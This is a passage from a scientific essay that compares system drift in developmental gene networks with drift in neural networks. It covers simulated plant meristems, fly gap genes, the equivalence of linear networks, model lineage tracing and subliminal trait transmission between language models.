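Evolution also has to be able to move between the working versions. If every path from one to another passes through versions that fail, a population will rarely get across. For the pyloric circuit, *Temperature compensation in a small rhythmic circuit* (2020) found paths through the settings of a model along which the rhythm speeds up but the cells keep firing in the same order. It is less clear whether such paths exist in development. *System drift in the evolution of plant meristem development* (Van der Jagt, Oud and Vroomans, 2026)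 cites an earlier three-gene model of stripe formation in which the working networks fell into a few disconnected groups, which would leave little room for drift.

### Rewiring in a simulated plant

Van der Jagt and colleagues simulated the evolution of the shoot apical meristem, the growing tip whose stem cells produce all the above-ground parts of a plant. Each simulated plant had a genome of genes and binding sites, which together determined how 14 genes regulated one another in a flat tissue of 130 cells. A plant's fitness depended on whether two of these genes ended up active in the right regions, while the other 12 could be active anywhere. In each simulation, a population of 1,000 plants reproduced with random mutations for 50,000 generations.

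Of 20 populations, 15 evolved the target pattern well enough to score at least 75 out of 100 for fitness. Most regulatory links between genes lasted a few hundred to a few thousand generations, much as they did in a control simulation without selection. A few lasted more than 5,000 generations, and these appeared as fitness rose, which suggests that the pattern depended on them. The 5,000-generation cutoff is slightly low, because the longest-lived link in the control lasted 7,100 generations.

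To see what happened after fitness stopped rising, the researchers made five copies of each of the eight fittest populations and let the copies evolve separately for another 50,000 generations. They set aside the copies of two populations whose fitness was still increasing. In the rest, even the long-lasting links gradually disappeared and new ones became established, and copies with the same ancestor changed in different ways. In one family, gene 0 activated gene 8 in the ancestor. After removing redundant links, the researchers found that gene 0 still activated gene 8 in two of the five descendants, while gene 1 did so in two others and gene 5 in the last.

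To follow the takeover by gene 5, they deleted the link from gene 0 to gene 8 in each generation and measured how much fitness the plant lost. For about 60,000 generations the loss was large. Then a mutation allowed gene 5 to activate gene 8 as well, and the loss began to shrink. Eventually the lineage lost the old link with little effect on fitness. A researcher who had tested the link at any time in those 60,000 generations would have correctly called it essential, but wrongly expected the lineage to keep it.

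A replacement regulator could have a different expression pattern from the original, as long as the two overlapped where their target needed activation. Genes with more copies were no more likely to have their long-lasting links rewired, even though gene duplication is an obvious source of such overlap. The networks also diverged when the researchers used six unconstrained genes instead of 12. They diverged even without random noise in gene expression, so selection for resistance to that noise cannot be the whole explanation.

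These results depend on how freely the model lets genes acquire new regulators. Van der Jagt and colleagues contrast their model with a more restrictive one from 2007, in which drift occurred while selection was changing a trait but not while selection held it constant.

They also looked for rewiring in six species of flowering plant. Near the *SEPALLATA* genes, which help to specify the organs of a flower, they counted 1,658 stretches of non-coding DNA conserved in at least some of the species. Only three were present in all six. Genes that shared some of these stretches rarely differed greatly in expression, but genes that shared none could still be active in very similar sets of organs. This is consistent with the simulation but is less direct evidence, because conserved DNA is only a rough guide to which regulatory links exist and the expression data are averages over whole organs.

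### Compensatory drift

Compensatory drift begins with two traits that share genes. Suppose conditions change and selection favours a new version of one trait. The mutations that produce it also disturb the other trait, which selection had been keeping constant. Individuals with further mutations that restore the disturbed trait leave more offspring, so those mutations spread. A related species that never experienced the new conditions keeps the old mechanism, so the two species share the restored trait but produce it through different mechanisms.

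This route requires a trait that is not robust to the original change, since otherwise selection would have nothing to repair. McColgan and DiFrisco cite simulations in which this kind of drift is faster than neutral drift. This route could also be common because many genes affect more than one trait, but researchers who find system drift usually can't tell which route produced it.

The gap genes of flies show how one set of changes can offset another. Wotton, Jiménez-Guri and colleagues (2015), in *Quantitative system drift compensates for altered maternal inputs*, compared *Drosophila melanogaster* with the scuttle fly *Megaselia abdita*, two species separated by about 180 million years of evolution. In both species, the mother places RNA from the gene *bicoid* at the head end of the egg, but in the scuttle fly it reaches about twice as far towards the tail. Only *Drosophila* mothers supply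 RNA from a second gene, *caudal*. These inputs activate the gap genes, which then repress one another until each is active in its own regions.

Because of the altered inputs, the scuttle fly's gap genes first become active further towards the tail than in *Drosophila*. In the rear of the embryo, the regions where these genes are active also start shifting forward later, but then shift further and faster. For example, the rear edge of one region where the gene *giant* is active moves forward by 18 per cent of the egg's length, compared with 9 per cent in *Drosophila*. The edges end up in nearly the same place, 71 per cent of the way from head to tail in the scuttle fly and 73 per cent in *Drosophila*.

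To find the cause, Wotton and colleagues reduced the activity of each gap gene in turn using RNA interference, which destroys a gene's RNA, and measured where the other gap genes were active. The same kinds of interaction exist in both flies, but some differ in strength. When they reduced *Krüppel* activity, the front region of *hunchback* activity spread towards the tail in 21 of 41 scuttle fly embryos. Recent measurements of *Drosophila* mutants had found no such shift. In general, gap genes active nearer the tail repress their neighbours towards the head more strongly in the scuttle fly, which accounts for the larger forward shifts.

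An experiment in *Drosophila* showed that the changed inputs affect gap gene expression. In embryos without maternal *caudal* RNA, expression of the rear gap genes started normally but later lay too far towards the tail, much like the delayed pattern in the scuttle fly.

RNA interference rarely eliminates a gene's activity completely, whereas many of the *Drosophila* results come from mutants that lack the gene. This difference might explain why reducing *hunchback* had a weaker effect on the gene *knirps* in the scuttle fly, but it can't explain the effects that were stronger there. The comparison also doesn't show whether the inputs changed first and the interactions later, or whether both changed together in small steps.

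### Equivalent linear systems

For simple systems, mathematics can specify exactly which changes leave a function intact. Schiffman and Ralph treat a gene network as a linear system, in which every effect is proportional to its cause. A list of numbers *x* gives the concentrations of *n* gene products, *u* is the input from the environment, and *y* is the trait that selection acts on:

dx/dt = Ax + Bu, y = Cx

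The matrix A describes how strongly each gene affects each other gene, B describes how the input affects the genes, and C describes how the genes determine the trait. If the system receives a brief pulse of input, the trait follows the curve h(t) = Ce^(At)B. This curve also determines the response to every other input, so two networks with the same curve can't be distinguished by observing only the input and the trait.

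An invertible matrix V is one whose effect another matrix, V⁻¹, can undo. For any such V, replacing A with VAV⁻¹, B with VB and C with CV⁻¹ leaves the curve h(t) unchanged, because each V in the formula cancels with a V⁻¹. But the new matrices describe a physically different network, since each entry of A is the strength of a particular regulatory interaction.

Schiffman and Ralph give the example of a two-gene oscillator in which only gene 1 affects the trait. Gene 2 activates gene 1, and gene 1 represses gene 2. After a pulse, gene 1 follows the curve sin t + cos t. In an equivalent network, gene 2 represses gene 1, gene 1 activates gene 2, and each gene also regulates itself. Gene 1 still follows exactly the same curve, but gene 2 follows a different one.

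A typical network of *n* genes can change in at least *n*² independent directions without altering the trait, and in more if it has more genes than it needs. However, small steps that preserve the trait do not connect all the equivalent networks. Any continuous series of two-gene networks between the two oscillators above must alter the output somewhere, because V would have to pass through a matrix that is not invertible. If the network also has a spare third gene that initially does nothing, there is a path that keeps the output the same. The spare links in the plant simulation similarly opened routes between networks that had each seemed fixed.

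Real gene networks are not linear, since a gene can't increase its output indefinitely. Schiffman and Ralph argue that their results may still hold approximately, because most nonlinear systems behave almost linearly over small changes.

A two-layer linear neural network has the same freedom. Its first weight matrix, W₁, turns the input into the activity of hidden units, and its second, W₂, turns that activity into the output. The whole network therefore multiplies its input by W₂W₁. For any invertible matrix P,

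W₂W₁ = (W₂P⁻¹)(PW₁)

so if the first layer changes by P, the second can change by P⁻¹ and the output stays the same for every possible input.

Consider a linear network with two inputs, *a* and *b*. Its first layer, W₁, is the identity matrix, which leaves the inputs unchanged, and its second layer is W₂ = [2, 3], so the output is 2a + 3b. Now let P be the matrix with rows (1, 1) and (0, 1), and replace W₁ with PW₁ and W₂ with W₂P⁻¹. The new first layer equals P, so it computes a + b and b. The new second layer is [2, 1], so the output is 2(a + b) + b, which is still 2a + 3b.

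| | Original network | Equivalent network |
|---|---|---|
| First hidden unit | a | a + b |
| Second hidden unit | b | b |
| Output | 2a + 3b | 2(a + b) + b = 2a + 3b |
| Output when a = b = 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Same, without the first hidden unit | 3 | 1 |

When both inputs are 1, removing the first hidden unit lowers the output by 2 in the original network and by 4 in the equivalent one. In an ablation experiment, the unit would therefore appear more important in the second network, even though both networks compute the same function. Layers also can't be exchanged between the two networks without causing an error. If we join the original W₂ to the new W₁, the output is 2(a + b) + 3b, which is 7 instead of 5. The error comes from the mismatch between the layers, since each works correctly with the other layer of its own network.

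Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, showed this kind of mismatch by letting the weights of two-layer linear networks drift randomly among equivalent solutions. At the start, they fitted a separate linear decoder to predict the desired output from the activity of the hidden units. As the weights changed, the networks' own outputs stayed correct, but the decoder's error rose rapidly. Like the original W₂ in the example above, the decoder had stayed fixed while the hidden layer changed. Interpretability researchers use similar decoders, often called probes, to read information from a model's internal activity. A probe's failure on a later checkpoint therefore does not prove that the model has lost the information.

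### Drift caused by training noise

Braun and colleagues changed the weights directly, so their result does not show whether training would do the same. Unlike mutation, gradient descent changes weights only in directions that reduce the loss, the measure of error that training minimises. Moving along a set of equally good solutions does not reduce the loss, so training without noise should stop there. Ratzon, Derdikman and Barak (2024, *Representational drift as a result of implicit regularization*) confirmed in simulations that gradient descent without noise produced no further change once the loss had levelled off.

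Practical training is noisy, however, because stochastic gradient descent estimates each step from a small random sample of the data. *Stochastic Gradient Descent-Induced Drift of Representation in a Two-Layer Neural Network* (Pashakhanloo and Koulakov, 2023) analyses the effects of this noise in a linear network. When noise moves the weights in a direction that raises the loss, later steps push them back, so the weights only fluctuate. Nothing reverses movement towards other equally good solutions, so those movements add up to a random walk. This drift was slower for inputs that the network encountered more often.

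Some of this noise comes from data that the network has learned to ignore, as Pashakhanloo (2025), in *Contribution of task-irrelevant stimuli to drift of neural representations*, showed. One of the networks in that work is an autoencoder, which compresses its input into a narrow hidden layer and then reconstructs it. The hidden layer can't hold all the variation in the input, and whatever it leaves out still causes small weight updates. If the input has *n* dimensions, of which the hidden layer keeps *p* with a variance of 1 each, and the variance λ of each ignored dimension is small, the rate of drift is approximately

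D ≈ η³λ²(p − 1)(n − p) / 32

Here η is the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. It appears cubed because the noise moves the weights between solutions indirectly. The noise first pushes the weights slightly off the set of solutions, and it has a component along the set only once they are off it. Halving the learning rate therefore cuts this drift to an eighth. Developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of training, which should slow the drift considerably.

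According to the formula, drift also vanishes when *p* equals *n*, because the network then ignores none of its input. Pashakhanloo tested the dependence on *p* with images of handwritten digits reduced to 20 dimensions. As the hidden layer grew, the drift rate rose to a peak and then fell to zero at 20, as the theory predicted. Random noise added directly to the weights resembles mutation more closely, because it doesn't depend on the data. When this noise was strong in a related network, drift kept increasing with the size of the output layer.

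*Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (2026) found that sampling noise along a component of the task disappears once the network has fully learned that component, unless the training labels contain random errors. Drift from sampling noise therefore requires some remaining error. Language models should meet this condition, since nobody can predict the next word of ordinary text with certainty.

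Continued training supplies noise, but it also corrects the errors that drift would cause. *Representations and generalization in artificial and brain neural networks* (2024) compared a network that kept learning with one whose readout weights were frozen while its hidden weights drifted at random. The first kept performing well because its readout continually adjusted to the changing hidden layer. The second got worse because its layers no longer matched, like those in the worked example that gave 7 instead of 5. *Stability through plasticity* (2025) models a case that needs no such adjustment, because the weights change only in directions that do not affect the readout's output. The biological distinction between neutral and compensatory drift is therefore harder to draw in a network, where the output may look constant throughout because training corrects each small disturbance almost as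 soon as it arises.

### Fine-tuning and compensation

Fine-tuning can also produce compensatory drift. Suppose the original network in the worked example, with hidden units *a* and *b*, has to learn a second output equal to a + b. Training might change the first hidden unit from *a* to a + b, which provides the new output directly. But the old output also uses this hidden unit, so it changes from 2a + 3b to 2a + 5b. If training still penalises errors in the old output, it can lower the second readout weight from 3 to 1, which restores the old output through a different mechanism.

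The new task allows this change but does not require it. The network could also have kept its hidden units unchanged and computed the new output by adding their activations. The solution it reaches depends on the starting weights and on how training adjusts each layer.

The penalty on the old output acts like stabilising selection. Developers can apply this pressure by mixing examples of the old task into the new training data, or by penalising the model for departing from its earlier answers. Some methods instead limit how much the individual weights that mattered for the old task can change. Braun and colleagues point out that preserving a function does not require this, because many combinations of weights implement the same function. A method that protects only outputs therefore leaves more room for system drift than one that protects weights.

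Compensation in training also differs from compensation in evolution, where a disturbed trait persists until a suitable mutation arises and selection then needs many generations to spread it. Gradient descent can calculate the disturbance and the correction from the same batch of data, if the batch includes both tasks. It also usually works on a single network, with no population in which different repairs compete. Compensation should therefore be much quicker and more reliable in networks, provided that the training data cover the behaviour. Ablation experiments are needed to test whether fine-tuning rearranges the circuits of language models.

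### Evidence from nonlinear networks

The exact results above are for linear networks, but practical networks are nonlinear. Many use units called ReLUs, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. When ReLUs lie between the layers, an arbitrary matrix P no longer cancels. We can still reorder the units without changing the function, multiply a unit's incoming weights by a positive number and divide its outgoing weights by the same number, or split a unit into two copies that divide its outgoing weights between them.

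Braun and colleagues showed that a network's internal workings can change much more if it only has to keep giving the same answers on a particular set of inputs. They trained a ReLU network with 1,024 hidden units to classify handwritten digits, then altered its weights until the activity of the hidden units, plotted for 1,024 images, looked like a picture of two elephants. The network still assigned every training image to the same class as before. Because they searched for this solution deliberately, the experiment shows that such solutions exist but does not show that training would find them.

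Ratzon and colleagues trained a network to predict what a simulated animal moving along a corridor would see next, based on the animal's view. They added random noise to each weight update. The loss soon levelled off, but as training continued for much longer, fewer and fewer hidden units remained active, and each active unit carried more information about the animal's position. Nearly all of their 1,151 simulations, which covered various tasks, types of unit and training methods, showed fast learning followed by slow, directed change. With Adam and RMSprop, two widely used training methods, units became inactive even without added noise.

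This change moved networks towards flatter regions of the loss, where small alterations to the weights do less harm. Once a network reached such a region, it kept changing, but in no preferred direction. Schiffman and Ralph describe a similar tendency in evolution, where selection for robustness can push a population towards networks that tolerate mutation better. In both settings, drift can have a direction even though every solution along the way performs equally well.

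Weight decay, a common addition to training that pulls all weights towards zero, can likewise favour one equivalent solution over another. In the worked example, the squares of the weights add up to 15 in the original network and 8 in the equivalent one, so training with weight decay would favour the second network, although the outputs are identical.

Nonlinearity can also change the results of comparing activity. Researchers often compare which inputs produce similar patterns of activity across a whole layer, rather than matching individual units. In a nonlinear network that Pashakhanloo trained to report a position on a ring, individual hidden units came to respond to different positions as training continued, but the similarities between activity patterns stayed stable. In *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses*, Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth (2026) found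 nonlinear networks in which these similarities also drift, including networks trained on images.

They explain the effect with four ReLU units whose preferred directions are spaced evenly around a circle. Rotating all four directions by an angle φ loses no information, because a suitably rotated readout can still recover every input. But the similarity between the responses to two inputs at right angles is sin φ cos φ, which varies from 0 to one half as the units rotate. A similarity-based comparison would therefore show a substantial change between versions that are equally good for any task in which no direction on the circle is special.

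The type of noise also affects the form of the drift. *The geometry of representational drift in natural and artificial neural networks* (2022) compared several types of noise in image-recognition networks. Dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units during training, produced drift that closely resembled changes recorded in the visual cortex of mice.

Most of these experiments used small networks and a single task, and continued training long after performance had stopped improving. Developers of large language models typically stop training while the loss is still falling slowly. If a mechanism differs between two checkpoints of such a model, the cause may be drift among equally good solutions, or training may have produced a better one.

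## Step one: establish common descent or independent origin

A difference between two mechanisms is evidence of change only if both systems started with the same mechanism. When two lineages evolve a similar trait independently, biologists expect them to build it differently. When both inherited the trait from a common ancestor, a difference means that the mechanism changed in at least one lineage while the trait kept working. Related systems may share a mechanism simply because their ancestor had it, whereas the same mechanism in unrelated systems suggests that the task favours that solution.

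McColgan and DiFrisco list several signs of common ancestry, including the same position in the body, similarities too complex to have arisen twice, and similar genetic mechanisms. Relying on the last of these is risky in a study of system drift, because researchers who infer descent from the mechanism they want to compare will miss the cases in which it has drifted. They need evidence of descent that doesn't depend on that mechanism.

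### Wing patterns in *Heliconius*

The butterflies *Heliconius erato* and *H. melpomene* are both distasteful to predators and benefit if predators learn to avoid a single warning pattern. *Highly conserved gene order and numerous novel repetitive elements in genomic regions* describes them as distantly related within their genus and unable to exchange genes, since they never hybridise. Yet their wings are nearly identical where they live side by side, and the two species have diversified in parallel into more than 20 geographic races each.

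Much of this variation depends on the same three genes in both lineages, *optix*, *cortex* and *WntA*. *Perfect mimicry between Heliconius butterflies is constrained by genetics and development* reports that the wings of the two species changed in different ways when researchers disabled *WntA*. We would expect this result from convergence, because the two species did not inherit their shared pattern from a common ancestor. Someone who did not know that history could easily mistake the result for system drift, since the wings look the same but *WntA* works differently in each species.

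Even within one pair of species, some stretches of DNA can share ancestry while others have independent origins. *The genetic architecture of adaptation* concludes that the regulatory sequences around the shared genes are probably not homologous in the two lineages. But *Deep Convergence, Shared Ancestry, and Evolutionary Novelty* found that four of seven likely regulatory elements near *optix* and *WntA* in *H. melpomene* showed some homology to elements in *H. erato*. Three species that are more closely related to each other, including *H. melpomene*, shared narrow stretches of DNA around all three genes through common ancestry. Yet two of these species seem to have evolved matching patterns independently in the Guianas.

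Sometimes nobody can yet complete this step. In several *Papilio* swallowtails, some females mimic toxic species, and the gene *doublesex* switches between the female forms. *A shared gene but distinct dynamics regulate mimicry polymorphisms* (Sheikh, Doellman and colleagues, 2025) compared two species whose last common ancestor lived about 15 million years ago. In *P. alphenor*, *doublesex* activity rises sharply in mimetic females two days after they pupate. In *P. lowii*, its activity did not differ significantly between the two female forms at any stage. Of the genes whose activity did differ between the forms in *P. lowii*, 19.5 per cent also differed in *P. alphenor*. The switch may have evolved once, with later variants replacing the original ones and hiding the common origin, or it may have evolved several times. The first history would make this a case of system drift, and the second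 a case of convergence.

### Using an outgroup to find which lineage changed

Common descent shows that a mechanism changed, but it doesn't show in which lineage. This problem arose in the vulva comparison between *C. elegans* and *P. pacificus*. Biologists can often solve it with an outgroup, a species whose lineage split off before the other two split from each other. If the outgroup's mechanism matches that of one species, the simplest explanation is that the other species' mechanism changed.

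*Evolutionary Change in Gut Specification in Caenorhabditis* (Broitman-Maduro and Maduro, 2023) reviews a case with suitable outgroups. In these worms, the whole intestine descends from one cell of the eight-cell embryo, called E. In *C. elegans*, two proteins from the mother, SKN-1 and POP-1, start a cascade of transcription factors. MED-1 and MED-2 act first and help activate END-1 and END-3, which commit E to making gut. END-1 and END-3 then activate ELT-2, which makes E's descendants develop into working gut and keeps them that way. Embryos that lack both END genes make no gut, and most never hatch.

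*Caenorhabditis* species outside a group of close relatives called the Elegans supergroup have no MED or END genes. In one of them, *C. angaria*, the gene *elt-3* performs the function of the END genes. It is active in E and its early descendants, and embryos without it make no gut. *C. elegans* also has *elt-3* but uses it mainly in the epidermis, and its embryos develop normally without it.

Comparing these two species alone can't show whether the *C. elegans* lineage gained the MED and END genes or the *C. angaria* lineage lost them. *C. monodelphis*, which branched off before the other known species of the genus, and *C. portoensis* also lack these genes, and in both species *elt-3* is active in the early gut lineage. Broitman-Maduro and Maduro conclude that *elt-3* is the older mechanism and that the lineage leading to the Elegans supergroup replaced it, probably after a duplicate of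 *elt-3* became the first END gene. Researchers removed *elt-3* in *C. angaria* but not in *C. monodelphis* or *C. portoensis*, so for those two species the evidence is only where the gene is active. The order of the later steps is speculative because no known species has an intermediate set of genes.

The old mechanism has also left a trace in *C. elegans*. The long form of the worm's own ELT-3 protein can still start gut development if researchers force early embryonic cells to make it, though the species no longer appears to use the protein for this.

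An outgroup is less useful if its own mechanism is too different. *C. elegans* embryos without POP-1 make extra gut, while *C. briggsae* embryos without it make none. The outgroup *C. angaria* also makes no gut without POP-1, which suggests that *C. elegans* changed. About 20 per cent of *C. elegans* embryos still make gut without SKN-1 and almost no *C. briggsae* embryos do, but reducing SKN-1 has no visible effect in *C. angaria*, so the outgroup doesn't indicate which of the other two changed. The difference between *C. elegans* and *C. briggsae* probably depends on how many sites near the END genes bind MED proteins, because removing some of these sites from *C. elegans* makes it respond to the loss of POP-1 as *C. briggsae* does. *C. angaria* has neither the END nor the MED genes, so it can't show how many sites the common ancestor had.

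### Sorting model comparisons by what the models inherit

Researchers can often examine a neural network's ancestor directly, because they can run a stored checkpoint and disable its parts years later. Biologists who compare living animals almost never have this option and must reconstruct the ancestor from its descendants.

A comparison between two models is a true analogue of system drift only if the models inherited their weights from a common ancestor that already showed the behaviour on the stated inputs. Suppose two companies fine-tune the same base model to write legal summaries, which the base could not do. The models are related, but each acquired the behaviour separately, much as the *Heliconius* species evolved matching wings with inherited genes. Researchers can check whether the ancestor had the behaviour by running the base model on the same inputs. Because it may succeed only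 some of the time, they need to decide beforehand what level of performance counts as having the behaviour.

| Relationship | What the models share | Closest biological comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoints of one run | Trained weights, passed directly from the earlier to the later | Ancestor and descendant |
| Fine-tuned versions of one base | The base's trained weights | Sister species |
| A base and its continued pretraining | Trained weights, followed by much more general training | Ancestor and distant descendant |
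| Teacher and distilled student with separate bases | The teacher's outputs | Mimicry |
| Different seeds of one recipe | Design and data, but no trained weights | Convergence under similar conditions |
| Separate model families | Often some data and design choices | Convergence |

The first three relationships can involve system drift if the ancestor had the behaviour. Fine-tuned versions of one base model match the biological cases most closely, because each version has had time to change since they separated. They are also no more independent of each other than sister species are, which matters for any estimate of how often mechanisms change. With two checkpoints of one training run, the direction of change is known, so no outgroup is needed.

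Models from different seeds, like Schiffman's three small transformers, are cases of convergence. So are models that start from the same random weights but see their data in a different order, because an untrained network has no behaviour for them to inherit.

### Shared data, distillation, merging and new versions

Models from different families are often trained on much of the same web text. Shared data can produce similar mechanisms, just as similar environments can produce similar bodies, but the models don't inherit those mechanisms from the data. The similarities are therefore still a case of convergence, though a weaker one than if the models had been trained on unrelated data.

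In distillation, a student model learns to imitate a teacher's outputs. The behaviour has a common origin, but the student has to build its own mechanism for it. Neither common descent nor convergence describes this well, because the student doesn't inherit the mechanism and convergence usually implies independent origin. Mimicry is a closer analogy, since a mimic's appearance depends on the species it imitates but its genes don't come from that species. If the student and teacher started from the same base model, they are also related by descent. System drift is then possible for behaviours that were already in the base model, but not for those the student learned from the teacher's outputs.

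Merging combines the weights of several models, often by taking a weighted average, so the result has two or more parents. Averaging tends to work when the parents come from one base, because corresponding weights then still have similar functions. Otherwise it can fail, as the earlier network that computes 2a + 3b shows. Reordering its two hidden units leaves the output unchanged, but averaging the reordered weights with the originals gives a network that computes 2.5a + 2.5b. If the parents share a base that had the behaviour, the merged model still descends from that base, and comparing it with its relatives is valid. If the parents acquired the behaviour separately, its mechanism may have several origins, and researchers would have to trace the components one by one, as with the regulatory DNA of *Heliconius*.

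Developers may train a new version of a model from random weights and still give it the next number in the series, so a version number does not establish descent. Comparing such a version with the previous one is a study of convergence.

### Checking descent from weights and activity

Developers don't always disclose how they made a model. Liu, Ning and colleagues (2026), in *FNF*, describe developers who copy another model's weights, make superficial changes and present the result as original.

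Training records can also be wrong by accident. EleutherAI's Pythia models are small language models with many public checkpoints, and the related PolyPythia collection repeats the training with different seeds. Three of these repeats, the "weight-seed" models, were meant to share the data order of the original Pythia-160M but start from different random weights. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found that the weights differed from the original's at step 0 but were identical to them at step 1, apparently because of a reset. To confirm that the finished models descended from the reset weights, they examined rows of the weight matrix that correspond to no text in the training data. Training only shrinks these rows, and in all three finished models the rows still pointed in almost exactly the same direction as at step 1. A researcher who assumed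 the models had independent starts would have misread both their similarities and their differences.

Comparing weights directly is harder if someone has reordered a model's units or changed its size. Liu and colleagues therefore compare the units' activity instead. They feed ten passages from Wikipedia to both models and use independent component analysis, a method from brain imaging, to divide each model into 64 groups of units that tend to be active together. They track the average activity of each group through a passage and calculate the rank correlation between every group in one model and every group in the other. After averaging over the passages, they report the highest of the 4,096 correlations.

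| Models | Relationship | Score |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B and its chat version | Base and fine-tuned version | 0.95 |
| LLaMA2-7B-chat and Llemma-7B | Same base, the second with 700 billion tokens of further training | 0.83 |
| LLaMA2-7B-chat and Vicuna-v1.5 | Same base, the second with 370 million tokens of further training | 0.60 |
| EvoLLM-JP-7B and its three parents | Merged model and parents | 0.84 to 0.96 |
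| Mistral-7B and Solar-10.7B | Base and version with added layers | 0.57 |
| ChatGLM2-6B and ChatGLM3-6B | Successive versions with the same architecture | 0.58 |
| Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-3B | Same family, different sizes | 0.54 |
| Qwen2.5-7B and LLaMA3-8B | Separate families | 0.38 |
| LLaMA2-7B-chat and Amber | Same architecture, trained separately | 0.30 |
| ChatGLM2-6B and GLM4-9B | New version with a different architecture and training | 0.29 |

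The method also recognised models after researchers had removed half their parameters, with scores from 0.50 to 0.97. An older measure of overall similarity in activity did worse on unrelated models. It gave ChatGLM2-6B and LLaMA3-8B a score of 0.91, compared with 0.32 on the new measure.

High scores are good evidence of descent, but scores between about 0.5 and 0.6 are ambiguous. Solar and Vicuna, which inherited weights, fall in this range, and so do Qwen models of different sizes, which may share only data and training methods. Picking the best match among thousands of pairs also raises the score of unrelated models. The score does not measure how far two models have diverged, since Vicuna scores lower than Llemma despite far less additional training. Even a score of 0.95 does not show that a particular circuit has stayed the same, because the score comes from only the best-matching pair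 of groups.

### Subliminal learning

Some experiments suggest that shared starting weights also affect how models respond to further training. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) gave a teacher model a trait, such as a fondness for owls, and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed any sequence that broke a strict format, then fine-tuned a student on the rest. When the student had the same base model as the teacher, it also came to prefer owls. According to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), students named the teacher's favourite animal or tree more than 60 per cent of the time, compared with 12 per cent when the teacher had no favourite.

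Numbers generated by a teacher model based on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano affected a student with the same base but not one based on Qwen2.5. The exception was GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which passed traits to each other despite being different models. Cloud and colleagues attribute this to a common origin, since OpenAI probably trained both from the same checkpoint. The later journal version, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, broadens the condition for transmission to base models that are the same or "behaviourally matched".

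Cloud and colleagues also proved that, if teacher and student share their starting weights, one sufficiently small training step on the teacher's outputs moves the student towards the teacher, whatever the outputs are about. A simplified version of the argument is short. Suppose the teacher's extra training changed its weights by a small amount Δ. On any input, its output then differs from the student's by about JΔ, where the matrix J records how each output responds to each weight. A gradient step that reduces the squared difference changes the student's weights by ηJᵀJΔ, where η is the learning rate. The overlap between this change and the teacher's is

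Δ · (ηJᵀJΔ) = η|JΔ|²

which can't be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher's change. A student with other starting weights has a different J, and the same outputs may push its weights in directions unrelated to Δ.

Two follow-ups found the same dependence on a common base. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) tested whether three animal preferences transferred between OLMo and Qwen models, in both directions, and the largest increase was from 11.9 to 13.2 per cent. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues trained a Qwen teacher to count letters and had it answer unrelated questions (*Beyond Owls*, 2026). Training on those answers raised a Qwen student's counting accuracy from 27.3 to 44.1 per cent, and to 59.8 per cent in a stronger setup. A student based on Nemotron, a different family, reached 9.5 per cent, against 9.3 per cent for its control.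 Nemotron could learn the task, since direct training brought it to 80.9 per cent.

Tang and colleagues showed that a student model does not strictly need to share a starting point with its teacher to pick up the teacher's preference for an animal. They varied what the base models shared and trained many students under different settings. They then counted the students that were more likely to name the teacher's animal than any control student was. The control students were trained on numbers from a model without the preference.

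| What the two base models shared | Students above every control (per cent) | Median gain among those students (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia: same model | 97 | 35.3 |
| Pythia: starting weights, but not data order | 47 | 6.0 |
| Pythia: data order, but not starting weights | 16 | 1.9 |
| Pythia: neither | 19 | 0.8 |
| OLMo: same model | 86 | 9.6 |
| OLMo: starting weights, but not training data | 37 | 2.1 |
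| OLMo: training data, but not starting weights | 48 | 3.4 |
| OLMo: neither | 37 | 2.5 |

Common starting weights clearly strengthened the effect in Pythia, but in OLMo they made no evident difference unless the models were identical. The earlier tests between families may therefore have failed because the effect was too weak to appear in a few tests. The strongest results between different Pythia models often required long training that also damaged the students' general language ability. Identical models had no consistent advantage when students learned from the teacher's full next-word probabilities instead of its numbers. However, those probabilities include the animal words themselves, so they offer a more direct route.

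The effect also depends on how researchers train the student. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) reports that the effect disappears when training updates all the weights, and attributes it to LoRA, a method that trains only a small set of added weights. Tang and colleagues did produce the effect while updating all the weights, but only with plain stochastic gradient descent, not with AdamW, a widely used alternative.

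Subliminal learning is therefore a poor test of ancestry, because it can occur between unrelated models and may not occur between close relatives. Early Pythia checkpoints passed on preferences only weakly, even to students that started from the same checkpoint. Tang and colleagues also retrained Pythia-160M with its original starting weights, data order and training software, but on different hardware. Preferences passed between this copy and the original only about as strongly as between models trained with different data orders.

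## Step two: choose the level at which the mechanisms are compared

After establishing common descent, researchers must decide how finely to describe a mechanism before they can say whether it has changed. The two linear networks that compute 2a + 3b have the same mechanism if we describe only how each input affects the output, but different mechanisms if we describe what each hidden unit computes. Biologists face the same problem with the clock that divides a vertebrate embryo into segments.

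### The vertebrate segmentation clock

Vertebrae develop from somites, blocks of tissue that form one after another, from head to tail, out of a strip of tissue at the rear of the embryo. DiFrisco and Jaeger, in *Homology of process* (2021), divide somite formation into three activities. Each cell in the strip has a genetic oscillator, in which certain genes switch on and off in a regular cycle. Neighbouring cells exchange signals that keep their cycles in step. As the embryo grows, cells end up farther from the tail, and their cycles slow and stop, which fixes the boundaries of the next somite. All three activities occur in fish, birds and mammals.

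In 2011, developmental biologists published a search for the genes that follow this cycle in mouse, chicken and zebrafish. They cut out the rear half of the strip on each embryo's right side and measured gene activity in it. They used the position of a known wave of gene activity on the intact left side to work out how far through the cycle the embryo had been. They then arranged about 20 embryos per species by their position in the cycle and looked for genes whose activity rose and fell over one full cycle.

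An estimated 40 genes cycle in zebrafish, 82 in mice and 100 in chickens. In all three species, the cycling genes belonged to the Notch, FGF and Wnt signalling pathways, although the evidence for FGF and Wnt in zebrafish came from only two genes. But only the counterparts of *Hes1* and *Hes5*, whose proteins repress other genes, cycled in all three species. The filtered lists for mouse and chicken shared only two other genes.

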